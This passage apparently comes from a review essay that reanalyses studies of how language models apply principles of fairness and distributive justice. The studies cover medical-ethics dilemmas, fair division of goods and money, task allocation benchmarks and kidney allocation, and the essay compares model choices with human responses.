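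To produce the labels, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a disease, its symptoms and two principles meant to conflict, and had it write a case. They also prompted a language model to criticize the draft as a clinician and as an ethicist. An automated procedure then assigned principles to the two actions again, and in most of the cases that were kept, these principles matched the intended ones. Finally, six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds edited or removed implausible and one-sided cases. The models being tested never saw the labels. GPT-4.1 was itself one of those models, though its win rate for justice was no higher than that of several others.

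Justice ranked first, but no case set it against non-maleficence because all such drafts failed the checks, so the study can't show which of the two a model would choose. The number of answers in one analysis also implies that only 119 of the 208 cases included justice. With that many cases, random choices would reach Qwen3-14B's 57 percent about one time in fourteen. The results near 70 percent are much too high for chance, but they come from one answer per case, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the order of the actions.

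### What counted as equal shares

Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four types and report that the models chose equality, or equal distribution of resources, more often than need or equity. Their definitions are narrower than these words suggest:

| Type of justice | What the action takes into account | Closest distributive principle |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Other patients who are sicker or worse off may require the same resources | Need |
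| Equity | Distance, language or other barriers keep some patients from getting the same care | Equal access |
| Equality | A very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, takes too much of the budget | Equality or efficiency |
| Overall benefit | Patients with rare diseases as a group may lose if, for example, a trial enrolls someone unlikely to finish | Efficiency |

Under the third definition, a model can choose "equality" by refusing to spend $2 million on one patient. Someone who wants equal shares might refuse, but so might someone who wants the largest total benefit, because the same money could help many other people. The result is therefore weak evidence that models prefer equal shares, since it could equally reflect a reluctance to pay for very expensive treatments.

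It is also weak evidence that models put equality above need. The paper's direct comparisons set justice against another medical principle, not one type of justice against another. Suppose 60 cases offered an equality option and 20 offered a need option, and the models chose each option 70 percent of the time it was offered. Equality would then account for 42 choices and need for 14, although the models favored neither. The paper plots win rates for the four types, which would correct for this, but doesn't give the figures or the number of cases for each type. A direct test would make the model choose between giving two patients half a course of treatment each and giving the sicker one the full course.

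### Does an option win because it sounds fair?

An option might also win because of its wording. The instructions for writing the cases prohibited naming the ethical principles, which should have kept out the word "justice", but an action can sound fair without it. "Keep the budget available to all patients" sounds better than "refuse the woman's treatment", even if both describe the same decision. Readers can't check how the justice options were worded, because the only case printed in full doesn't have one. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the cases once a journal accepts the paper. Researchers could then rewrite each justice option in neutral language and see whether its win rate falls.

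Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, ran a similar check with three models on 50 other medical dilemmas, rewording the morally loaded sentences to different degrees. On average, fewer than 9 percent of decisions changed at any degree of rewording, compared with 3 percent when the models saw the original text again. Reversing the moral content changed 23 percent. If rewording had the same effect on Zhao and colleagues' cases, and every extra change went against justice, a 69 percent win rate would fall to about 63 percent. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole preference. But the comparison is rough, because Chandak and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer.

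Zhao and colleagues also claim that models favor different principles depending on who makes the decision. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. The researchers call this "authority bias", but the cases differ in more than the decision-maker. A justice option appeared in 108 of the 124 committee cases but only 2 of the 47 individual cases, so the models rarely had to choose between autonomy and justice when an individual decided. Since the models tend to choose justice over autonomy, they would choose autonomy more often in those cases even if they ignored who was deciding. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance makes their results for justice unreliable, but it also affects the results for autonomy and beneficence. A better test would keep the case the same and change only the decision-maker.

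### How doctors weigh the same principles

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* has no human baseline. The six reviewers checked the cases but did not answer them, and Zhao and colleagues leave a comparison with ethicists and specialists to future work, so the study can't show whether models give justice more weight than doctors would.

The closest comparison comes from Chandak and colleagues, who gave their 50 dilemmas to 20 physicians and 12 models. They avoided attaching a single principle to each action. Instead, an action gets +1 for every principle it promotes, −1 for every principle it violates and 0 for the rest. Holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, for example, promotes beneficence and non-maleficence in one case but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers then estimated a weight w for each principle from the choices:

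log-odds of choosing the first action = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here d is the first action's mark on a principle minus the second action's mark. Suppose the first action promotes autonomy and violates justice, the second does the reverse, and neither involves the other two principles. Then d is 2 for autonomy and −2 for justice. With weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for justice, the log-odds are 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the chance of choosing the first action is 73 percent. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

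The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44.4 percent, often at the expense of justice or of avoiding harm. GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it between 6.1 and 12.8 percent. The other nine models differed from the physicians' average by no more than individual physicians often do.

The two studies posed different kinds of decisions, so together they don't show that doctors put autonomy first while models put justice first. Chandak and colleagues told the models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, and respecting the patient's wishes is a large part of that job. In nearly all of Zhao and colleagues' justice cases, a committee was making the decision. The same doctor might well defend a patient's choice as an adviser but vote against funding an expensive drug as a committee member.

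The doctors also disagreed with each other. In 21 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same action. Each model usually gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, even in the cases that divided the doctors. A patient who asks another doctor may therefore hear a different opinion, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same answer. A model that always followed the majority of doctors would not restore this variety, because it would never give the advice that a third of doctors would have given.

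### Describing patients as rich or marginalized

Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions*, tested whether irrelevant facts about a patient change which principle a model follows. They wrote 100 clinical scenarios, each with a yes-or-no choice between two principles, and added one of 53 descriptions of the patient's income, identity or social position. Nine openly available models answered every version ten times, about half a million prompts in total. Besides the four medical principles, the options included utilitarianism, which favors the greatest total benefit and so is close to efficiency.

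All nine models changed some of their answers. When the description indicated a high income, they chose the utilitarian option more often, and beneficence and non-maleficence less often. When it indicated membership in a marginalized group, they chose autonomy more often. A post of the same title on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse (2025), which reproduces the journal abstract, quotes a statement that the shifts occurred even when the detail was irrelevant to the scenario.

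An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*, gives the size of the largest shift. Utilitarian choices made up 6.7 percent of answers when the description was "Black Transgender woman (she/her)" and 17.0 percent when it was "Billionaires". These percentages include answers to scenarios without a utilitarian option. If each of the five principles appeared in 40 of the 100 scenarios, the utilitarian option would have been chosen in about 17 percent of the scenarios that offered it for the first description and 43 percent for the second.

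The confidence intervals around these figures (6.2 to 7.2 and 16.3 to 17.8 percent) are about as narrow as 9,000 independent answers would give, but the 9,000 answers for each description came from nine models answering the same 100 scenarios repeatedly. Other scenarios might produce rather different percentages. The shift is more reliable, because the scenarios stayed the same while the description changed.

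These results may show a bias against the rich rather than favoritism towards them. The models made utilitarian choices more often when the patient was a billionaire, and such a choice can mean withholding something from the patient because other people would benefit more from it. This may be because a billionaire could buy care elsewhere, which would be a reasonable consideration when deciding who should get public money, but not when deciding whether a treatment is too dangerous. For marginalized patients, more respect for autonomy could mean taking their wishes seriously, or accepting a refusal of treatment that a doctor would have questioned in another patient.

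The models chose justice and non-maleficence in more than 30 percent of answers each, which fits the strong showing of justice in the rare-disease cases. However, the models came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. The scenarios also involved deciding what to do in one person's case, which is a different task from choosing between two named patients.

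### Moral theories and distributive principles

O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025), in *The Morality of Probability*, compared broader moral theories. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Phi-4) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 18 dilemmas, three on each of six themes, including economics and resource allocation. Each dilemma had short, medium and long versions and five possible outcomes meant to represent five theories. The models ranked all five outcomes from most to least moral, instead of choosing between two, and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated everything ten times.

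In a separate task, each model wrote its own answer to each dilemma and scored how well that answer fitted each theory. The table's figures for economics and resource allocation are calculated from the percentage deviations in the paper.

| Theory | Average score | Score in economics and resource allocation | Fit of the models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 88.6 | 88.2 | 72.5 |
| Virtue | 87.7 | 87.5 | 60.5 |
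| Utilitarian | 85.5 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Deontological | 81.5 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| Libertarian | 61.0 | 51.8 | 39.4 |

The libertarian outcomes came last by a wide margin in all six models. The order at the top is much less certain. Care leads virtue by less than one point, and the models' own answers fit the utilitarian theory best. The order also depends on whether it is based on ranks or scores. GPT-4.1 put the utilitarian outcome first more often than any other but gave it only the fourth-highest average score, which can happen if an option is the favorite in many dilemmas and does badly in the rest. Whether such a model "prefers" utilitarianism depends on whether first places or averages matter more.

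Wording is a problem here too. The care outcomes were meant to express empathy and the libertarian ones freedom from interference, so the care outcomes may simply have sounded kinder. The models moved towards utilitarianism when they wrote their own answers, which suggests that Claude's phrasing influenced how they ranked the ready-made ones. This evidence is limited because the models scored their own answers and may have misjudged them.

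The most relevant result for distributive justice is the low libertarian score in economics and resource allocation. O'Doherty and colleagues interpret it as a preference for distributing wealth equitably over letting a few accumulate it. But a low score for one option doesn't show which alternative the models favor, and the scores of the other four options hardly changed. The result also comes from only three dilemmas.

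Most of the five theories have no exact counterpart among the distributive principles. The utilitarian theory comes closest, since maximizing total happiness is a form of efficiency. Care ethics may favor those in need, but it also emphasizes personal relationships, so it could support helping a neighbor before a needier stranger. Deontology is based on universal duties, which may include treating people equally but do not settle how much each should get. Virtue ethics concerns good character and has no formula for shares. Under libertarianism, what matters is whether people acquired their property legitimately and whether anyone may take it from them, so shares can be equal or very unequal. None of the five outcomes represented maximin, so a high score for care doesn't show whether a model would accept a smaller total to help the worst-off person.

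## Dividing goods and work: experiments with formal measures of fairness

Kind wording can't help an option that consists only of numbers. In fair-division experiments, the prompt states how much each person values each item and asks for a fair division, and the researcher infers the principle from who ends up with what. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a desk, a piano and a clock, and each spreads 100 points over the items to show how much they want them:

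| | Desk | Piano | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The numbers come from a problem that Hosseini and Khanna (2025) devised for *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. A division is equitable if Ann values her share exactly as highly as Ben values his. It is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's share. It is proportional if each gets at least half of what they think the whole inheritance is worth, or a third if there are three heirs.

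| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's points | Ben's points | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Piano | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| Clock | Desk | 35 | 35 | Equitable |
| Desk | Piano and clock | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Desk and clock | Piano | 80 | 40 | Efficiency |

Neither heir envies the other under the envy-free division, because Ann values Ben's piano at only 20 points and Ben values Ann's desk at only 35. But the clock goes to nobody. If Ben also got it, Ann would envy him, since she values the piano and clock together at 55. The equitable division gives each heir 35 points, though giving both nothing would also be equitable. Ann would rather have the desk, and both heirs would do better under the envy-free division.

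No division of these items is proportional, because Ann needs at least two of them to reach 50 points and no single item is worth 50 to Ben. The standards conflict because the items cannot be divided. If the heirs could share the clock, with Ann keeping it for four months of the year and Ben for eight, each would have 56.7 points, and the division would be equitable, envy-free and proportional.

### When people choose equal shares

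Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a questionnaire that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people and published in 2007. Each problem has two or three recipients and three to six items, and three of the problems also include money. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. The models saw one problem at a time, whereas people had all ten on one questionnaire.

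In one problem, three recipients share four items. The table shows the four divisions that people proposed most often and which models favored each.

| Value of each recipient's share | Standard it meets | People | Most common answer of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | Equitable | 32.6% | no model |
| 48, 60, 52 | Envy-free and maximin | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48, 40, 52 | Envy-free | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
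| 48, 20, 97 | Efficiency | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

GPT-4o proposed the equitable division once in 100 replies, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna see this as a sign that models tolerate inequality. That is reasonable for Llama, whose usual answer leaves one recipient with 20 points and another with 97. It is less convincing for GPT-4o and Claude, because their usual answer gives every recipient more than the equitable division does and leaves nobody envious. Under the equitable division, two of the three recipients would prefer someone else's share.

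People don't always choose equality either. Several of the ten problems contain both a perfectly equal division and an envy-free one that people often proposed instead. The table shows five of them:

| Equal division | Envy-free alternative | Gap in the alternative | People choosing equality | People choosing the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 31, 31 | 32, 33, 32 | 1 | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| 45, 45, 45 | 52, 48, 51 | 4 | 9.3% | 50.0% |
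| 45, 45, 45 | 47, 48, 43 | 5 | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 45, 45, 45 (with money) | 45, 40, 50 | 10 | 55.1% | 12.7% |
| 45, 45, 45 | 48, 60, 52 | 12 | 32.6% | 28.1% |

Few people insisted on perfect equality when the alternative was almost equal and better for everyone. Across these five problems, support for equality was higher when the gap was at least 5 points, and highest in the problem with money, where equal shares did not reduce the total. Five selected problems can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that people weigh equality against the benefits given up to achieve it.

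Across all ten problems, 31 percent of human answers were equitable, compared with 6.5 to 8.5 percent of each model's. Where perfect equality was impossible, the most equal division available counted as equitable. Envy-free divisions made up 44 percent of human answers, 51 percent of Claude's and 41 percent of GPT-4o's. The division with the largest total made up 12 percent of human answers, 17 percent of Claude's and Gemini's, 24 percent of GPT-4o's and 36 percent of Llama's.

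These averages may overstate how often envy-free divisions were chosen deliberately. One problem has 28 envy-free divisions and only one that is perfectly equal, so dividing the items at random would produce an envy-free division far more often than a perfectly equal one.

People and models did agree in sometimes discarding an item that would have widened the gap between recipients. In a problem with two recipients, the two main items were worth 49 and 48 points to the recipients who got them, and a third was worth 5 points to either. Giving out the third item would have raised the total but made the division less equal. Seventy percent of people discarded it, and the models often did too.

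### Using money to even out shares

Money should make equality easier, because it can go to whoever has the least valuable item. In the problem with money from the table above, the obvious assignment of three items gives the recipients 45, 40 and 45 points, and there are 5 units of money, each worth one point. Giving all the money to the second recipient makes the shares equal, while giving it all to the third makes the division envy-free, because the third recipient values the first recipient's item at 50.

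More than half of the people found the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 percent of its replies and Gemini in 2 percent, while Claude and Llama never proposed it. Only Gemini proposed the envy-free division, in 4 percent of replies. Most replies from GPT-4o, Claude and Llama divided everything so that no share could be improved without reducing another, but nearly any way of handing out the money achieves that.

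A unit of money adds one point to the total whoever receives it, so a model that tries to maximize the total has no reason to prefer one recipient to another. In further test problems with money, every model except GPT-4o split the money evenly when the recipients had identical tastes. An even split preserves any inequality in how the items were divided. Suppose two people each get one item, both value one item at 30 and the other at 20, and there are 10 units of money to divide. An even split gives them totals of 35 and 25, while giving all the money to the person with the worse item gives each of them 30.

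### Choosing from a menu

Some models answer very differently when they choose a division from a menu instead of constructing one. Hosseini and Khanna gave them menus for five problems. The menus consisted mostly of the divisions people had proposed most often. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division in more than 60 percent of replies for every problem, and Claude chose it in more than 70 percent for every problem except the one with money. For one problem, GPT-4o had constructed the equal division in 1 of 100 replies but chose it from the menu more than 80 percent of the time.

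One explanation is that GPT-4o prefers equality but can't find the equal division by itself. The best evidence comes from prompts that gave the models a goal. When asked to divide Ann and Ben's inheritance for the largest total, the models found the right division in 88 to 100 percent of replies. When asked for equality, GPT-4o succeeded in 16 percent of replies, Claude in 12 percent, and Gemini and Llama in 1 percent each.

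The difference makes sense, because a model can maximize the total by giving each item to whoever values it most. The desk goes to Ann, who values it at 45 against Ben's 35, the piano goes to Ben and the clock to Ann. Finding the equitable division, in which Ann gets the clock, Ben gets the desk and the piano is left over, requires comparing whole shares. In their explanations, the models hand out goods one by one to people who value them highly. They also make wrong comparisons and misuse definitions.

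The same explanation doesn't work for Gemini, which chose the equal division from the menus in less than 2 percent of replies, or for Llama, which did so in less than 1 percent. When another menu offered only unequal divisions, the models still followed opposite principles, even though the calculation was already done for them. GPT-4o chose the division with the smallest gap (45, 45 and 25 points) in 89 percent of replies, and Claude did so in 73 percent. Gemini chose the one with the largest gap (92, 45 and 20) in 93 percent, and Llama did so in 73 percent. That division also has by far the largest total.

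The divisions that GPT-4o and Claude construct are therefore poor evidence of what they would choose from a menu. It is also unclear whether their menu choices are closer to human judgment, as Hosseini and Khanna suggest they are. In the problem where three recipients could get either 45 points each or 52, 48 and 51, only 9 percent of people proposed the equal division, while both models chose it from the menu more than 80 percent of the time. People had to construct their answers, so nobody knows what they would have picked from the same menu.

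A menu can also create a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise show. When Hosseini and Khanna added explanations of the fairness standards that each option met, Llama's most common choice became an equal division in four of the five problems, and the other models moved towards maximin in several. They suspect that words such as "equitable" and "maximin" drew the models to the options they described. If so, the explanations reintroduced the effect of naming principles, which numerical problems were supposed to avoid.

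The wording of the question also matters. All four models tended to maximize the total when the prompt asked for "the most desirable" division, or just for "an allocation", instead of the fairest one. Even irrelevant details could change the answer. With a prompt that required a fixed reply format, Gemini gave the same division 99 times out of 100 in one problem, but only 7 times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order.

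All four models date from 2024. Newer models that work through a problem before answering would probably make fewer of these errors, so the gap between constructing and choosing may have narrowed.

### Judging one's own share

Han and colleagues asked respondents to judge a finished division rather than construct one. In their pirate cases, ten items are divided among four pirates, and the researchers drew each item's value to each pirate at random between $1 and $50. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the respondent, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 in total. This is more than a proportional share, which would be a quarter of the treasure's value, or $59.

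Each division met one of seven conditions:

| Condition | What it means for the respondent |
|---|---|
| Large share | At least half the value of the treasure |
| Envy-free | No other share is worth more than the respondent's own |
| Proportional | At least a quarter of the value |
| Envy-free up to one item | Removing one item from an envied share would end the envy |
| Proportional up to one item | One more item would bring the share up to a quarter |
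| Maximin share | As much as the respondent could guarantee by making four piles and receiving the worst |
| Small share | Just below the maximin share |

Some respondents saw only their own share and others saw all four. Some also learned how much the other pirates valued the shares. The researchers asked respondents either whether their share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, and counted declining a swap as accepting the share. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer as the person paired with it, and how often it accepted its share under each question.

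| Respondent | Same answer as the person | Called the share acceptable | Declined to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 25% | 46% |

GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, ranks between the two smallest, Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B, so neither greater size nor better reasoning reliably brings a model closer to people. No model could match 100 percent of the human answers, because people disagree with one another. The 1,500 human answers cover 372 different questions, or about four answers per question. If three people out of four accept a share, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 75 percent of them. Models agreed with people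 most on large and small shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

Models and people ranked the conditions in much the same order, with envy-free divisions above proportional ones and the weaker conditions below both. But most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, accepted envy-free shares more often than people did and all other shares less often. Seeing the other pirates' shares also affected models and people differently. In the conditions that the researchers tested with and without this information, people accepted 80 percent of shares when they saw only their own and 86 percent when they saw all four. GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance fell from 33 to 19 percent, probably because it could see a share worth more than its own.

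Han and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for envy-freeness, but self-interest would produce the same answers. In an envy-free division, the respondent has the share they value most, so a selfish pirate would accept it. In each of the three weaker conditions, the researchers made another share worth more to the respondent, so a selfish pirate would object. To separate fairness from self-interest, the researchers would have to ask the models about a division among other people.

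The swaps support the selfish interpretation. Some respondents knew how much every pirate valued the shares, so they could tell whom a swap would help. When a swap would benefit both sides, all the models made it more than 80 percent of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, although a substantial fraction of people did. Phi-4-14B and both Gemini models were also more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves. Some of the people's generous swaps may have been mistakes, and carelessness could also explain why people missed swaps that would have helped both sides.

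Asking "Would you like to keep the treasure?" also invites a respondent to think about what they want. Han and colleagues had another language model label the written reasoning of three models. In response to the swap question, 65 to 97 percent of the reasoning concerned only the model's own payoff, except when the division was envy-free. When the models saw only their own share and were asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether they had a quarter of the value. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined an answer, but here it fits the choices. People's software agents may therefore apply a different standard of fairness when asked whether they want to trade than when asked whether their shares are acceptable.

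Changing the story mattered much less. Han and colleagues found no consistent effect when they replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with a prize or disaster relief supplies. Telling the models that they were generous or selfish had no consistent effect either. The models seem to differ from the people in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problem, who answered very differently when the story changed from need to taste. However, Han and colleagues did not specify in the new stories that anyone needed an item more than anyone else, and they showed their human respondents only the pirate version.

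The researchers also trained two models further on the human answers to make them respond more like people. Phi-4-14B improved on the question about acceptability, but only because it learned to give the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap question dropped by over 40 percent. Han and colleagues attribute these results to the small amount of human data, which came mostly from the United States and Canada, and do not rule out that such training could work.

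### Assigning work

Fairness may also involve a series of decisions, such as who gets the next job. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign work to twelve recipients over roughly 100 rounds. The recipients were smaller language models of very different ability, identified by labels such as "AAA" instead of names. The work was factual questions and mathematics problems. Each assignment counted as a benefit to the recipient, as a job benefits a worker. If a recipient failed, the assigning model could give the task to another.

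To measure inequality, the benchmark uses the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. It adds up the differences between all pairs of recipients and scales the sum by the average:

Gini = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of tasks that recipient i received, n is the number of recipients, x̄ is the average number of tasks, and the sum counts each pair twice. Suppose four workers get 4, 3, 2 and 1 tasks. The differences between the six pairs of workers add up to 10, so the sum in the formula is 20, and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.25. Equal numbers of tasks would give 0. If one worker got everything, the coefficient would be 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the number of workers grows.

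Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which rises with the length of the recipients' replies. The final score is

(1 − Gini) × return on investment

If the four workers' return were 40, the score would be 0.75 × 40 = 30. Shi and colleagues also scored some mechanical rules, and the table shows three of them beside four of the models. The printed scores differ from the products of the two columns, probably because the researchers calculated a score for each of 63 simulations and then averaged the scores.

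| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
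| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random assignment outscores 15 of the 20 models, and the rules for equality and for return outscore all of them. Shi and colleagues multiplied the two measures so that an allocator could not score well by sacrificing one of them. But the rule based only on return still outscores every model, even though it has the lowest equality of any allocator. Because doubling return offsets halving equality, the score contains a moral judgment about how much added return makes up for lost equality.

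The researchers conclude that most models lean strongly towards efficiency. Every model spread the work less evenly than chance, but none got more than 57 percent of the simple rule's return, as they did not always give the work to the right workers. Shi and colleagues found that one reason was that some of the lowest-scoring models kept relying on the public ratings of recipients shown at the start, rather than on the results. The models saw only the last three turns, which may have increased this reliance.

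A model may also have assigned the work just to get the questions answered, since the recipients were programs that don't need work. This would look like a preference for efficiency even if the model would share jobs evenly among people. The benchmark can't test that, because its recipients are language models and its baselines are mechanical rules. Shi and colleagues report no human allocators, so the results don't show whether people would have shared the work more evenly.

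The balance between equality and return also depended on the instructions. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each decision in a single sentence, its equality measure fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. The researchers also tested four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Promising rewards for equal distributions and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised equality by 0.08 on average, and lowered return by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Appealing to social norms or to fairness as a value of its own raised equality by only 0.03 and 0.02. The models may have responded more to rewards and threats out of obedience, since both make clear what the person in charge wants.

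### Luck, merit and the cost of sharing

In the work benchmark, the recipients who solve more problems also produce more, so a model that favors them may be following either desert or efficiency. Economists separate the two in experiments with impartial spectators, who decide how much other people earn and have no stake in the result.

In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) had pairs of workers compete at a five-minute encryption task. The winner of each pair started with $6 and the loser with nothing. The spectators, 271 business students at Cornell University, could then move money from the winner to the loser. In the first version, the better worker won. In the second and third, a coin flip decided the winner, but in the third the loser gained only 50 cents for every dollar taken from the winner.

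The table shows the average Gini coefficient after the spectators' decisions, next to pooled results from four representative American samples. For two workers, these studies use a scale on which 0 means equal pay and 1 leaves everything with the winner. (The formula above would stop at 0.5.)

| Spectators | Coin flip | Better worker won |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| American public | 0.29 | 0.57 |

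With a coefficient of 0.43, the winner gets about $4.29 and the loser $1.71. With a coefficient of 0.29, they get about $3.87 and $2.13. Both groups accepted more inequality when the winner had earned it. They differed most in their response to cost. Making redistribution expensive raised the students' coefficient by 0.21, but in representative American samples the effect is usually too small to distinguish from zero. A model that gave up equality to avoid waste would therefore resemble the students more than the public, and whether it was "more efficient than humans" would depend on the comparison group.

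Luck often affects pay less directly than a coin flip does. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) multiplied workers' output by random numbers that could differ between workers. If one worker completes 20 tasks with a multiplier of 1.1 and another completes 21 with a multiplier of 1, the first wins by 22 to 21 despite having done less. A sample of 1,170 Americans moved 27.6 percent of earnings to the loser when a coin flip might have decided the winner, but 23.3 percent when the workers had unequal multipliers.

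Part of this difference comes from a mistake about probability. Workers tend to perform at similar levels, so even a small advantage often decides who wins, but the spectators responded as if the effect of an advantage grew steadily with its size. When the researchers told them how likely the better worker was to have won, the difference shrank. The spectators, like GPT-4o in its unequal divisions, partly failed to apply a principle they seemed to hold.

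A limited search found no study that gives language models these spectator decisions, though one may exist. The design would suit them well because a spectator has no personal share at stake and can easily calculate an equal split. Equal pay means $3 each if redistribution is free. If half the transferred money is lost, it means taking $4 from the winner, which leaves each worker with $2. A model that maximized only the total would leave the winner with $6 in that version. One that took desert into account would treat a coin flip differently from a better performance. The design would not separate equality from maximin, since both lead to $3 each without the loss and $2 each with it.

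## Choosing between people: kidneys, housing and blame for illness

A kidney can't be split between two patients the way $6 can be split between two workers. Researchers have asked people to choose between patients for years, so they can give models the same cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) took three sets of cases from earlier human studies and gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They told the models that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who misses out will probably die within a year.

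The first set, by Duncan McElfresh and colleagues, has 14 pairs of patients. Each patient has an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of drinks per day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and a number of dependent children (0 to 2). The two patients differ in one trait in nine of the pairs, and in two or three traits in the other five. Each model answered all 14 pairs 60 times, in the same order as the human participants.

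When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with most people, who chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Most people also chose the patient with more children, as did GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer in 65 to 92 percent of its replies, depending on the pair. Claude's preference was unstable, because reversing the order of the patients changed its usual choice in five of the 14 pairs. The models also disagreed when traits favored different patients. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always chose a childless 18-year-old over a 32-year-old with two children, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97 percent of the time.

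Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percent.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that most models changed their choice in the same two pairs when the temperature was 0 or 2 instead of 1. At those settings, GPT-4o supposedly preferred the heavier drinker in one pair and the patient with fewer children in the other. This looks like a labelling error. If we swap the results for the two pairs, GPT-4o and five other models each have almost the same results at all three temperatures.

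### One dominant trait or several weighed together

The second set, by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, is better suited to ranking the traits. Patients are 30 or 70 years old, have one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and are either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These traits produce eight profiles and 28 pairs. Freedman's 289 respondents judged all 28 pairs, and Dickerson and colleagues had each model judge them all 30 times.

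They did not estimate a weight for each trait, as Chandak and colleagues did for medical principles. Instead, they ranked the profiles by win rate and inferred the priorities from the order. Their win rates also make it possible to calculate how often each trait prevailed. Of the 28 pairs, 16 match a younger patient with an older one, and the same is true for drinking and for health:

| Model | Younger patient won | Lighter drinker won | Healthier patient won |
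|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 78% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 76% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 86% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 87% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 89% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 93% | 69% |

A model that decided by age, and used drinking and then health only to break ties, would score 100 percent on age, 75 percent on drinking and 62.5 percent on health. Both DeepSeek models come close to this. Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash follow a similar pattern, but with drinking first. People gave age priority over drinking, but not absolutely. They ranked the eight profiles in the same order as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

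The difference between one dominant trait and several weighed together shows up when a patient has the most important trait and lacks the others. Suppose youth is worth 4 points, light drinking 3 and good health 2:

| Patient | Age | Drinking | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 70 (0) | One drink a month (3) | Healthy (2) | 5 |
| Karl | 30 (4) | Five drinks a day (0) | Skin cancer in remission (0) | 4 |

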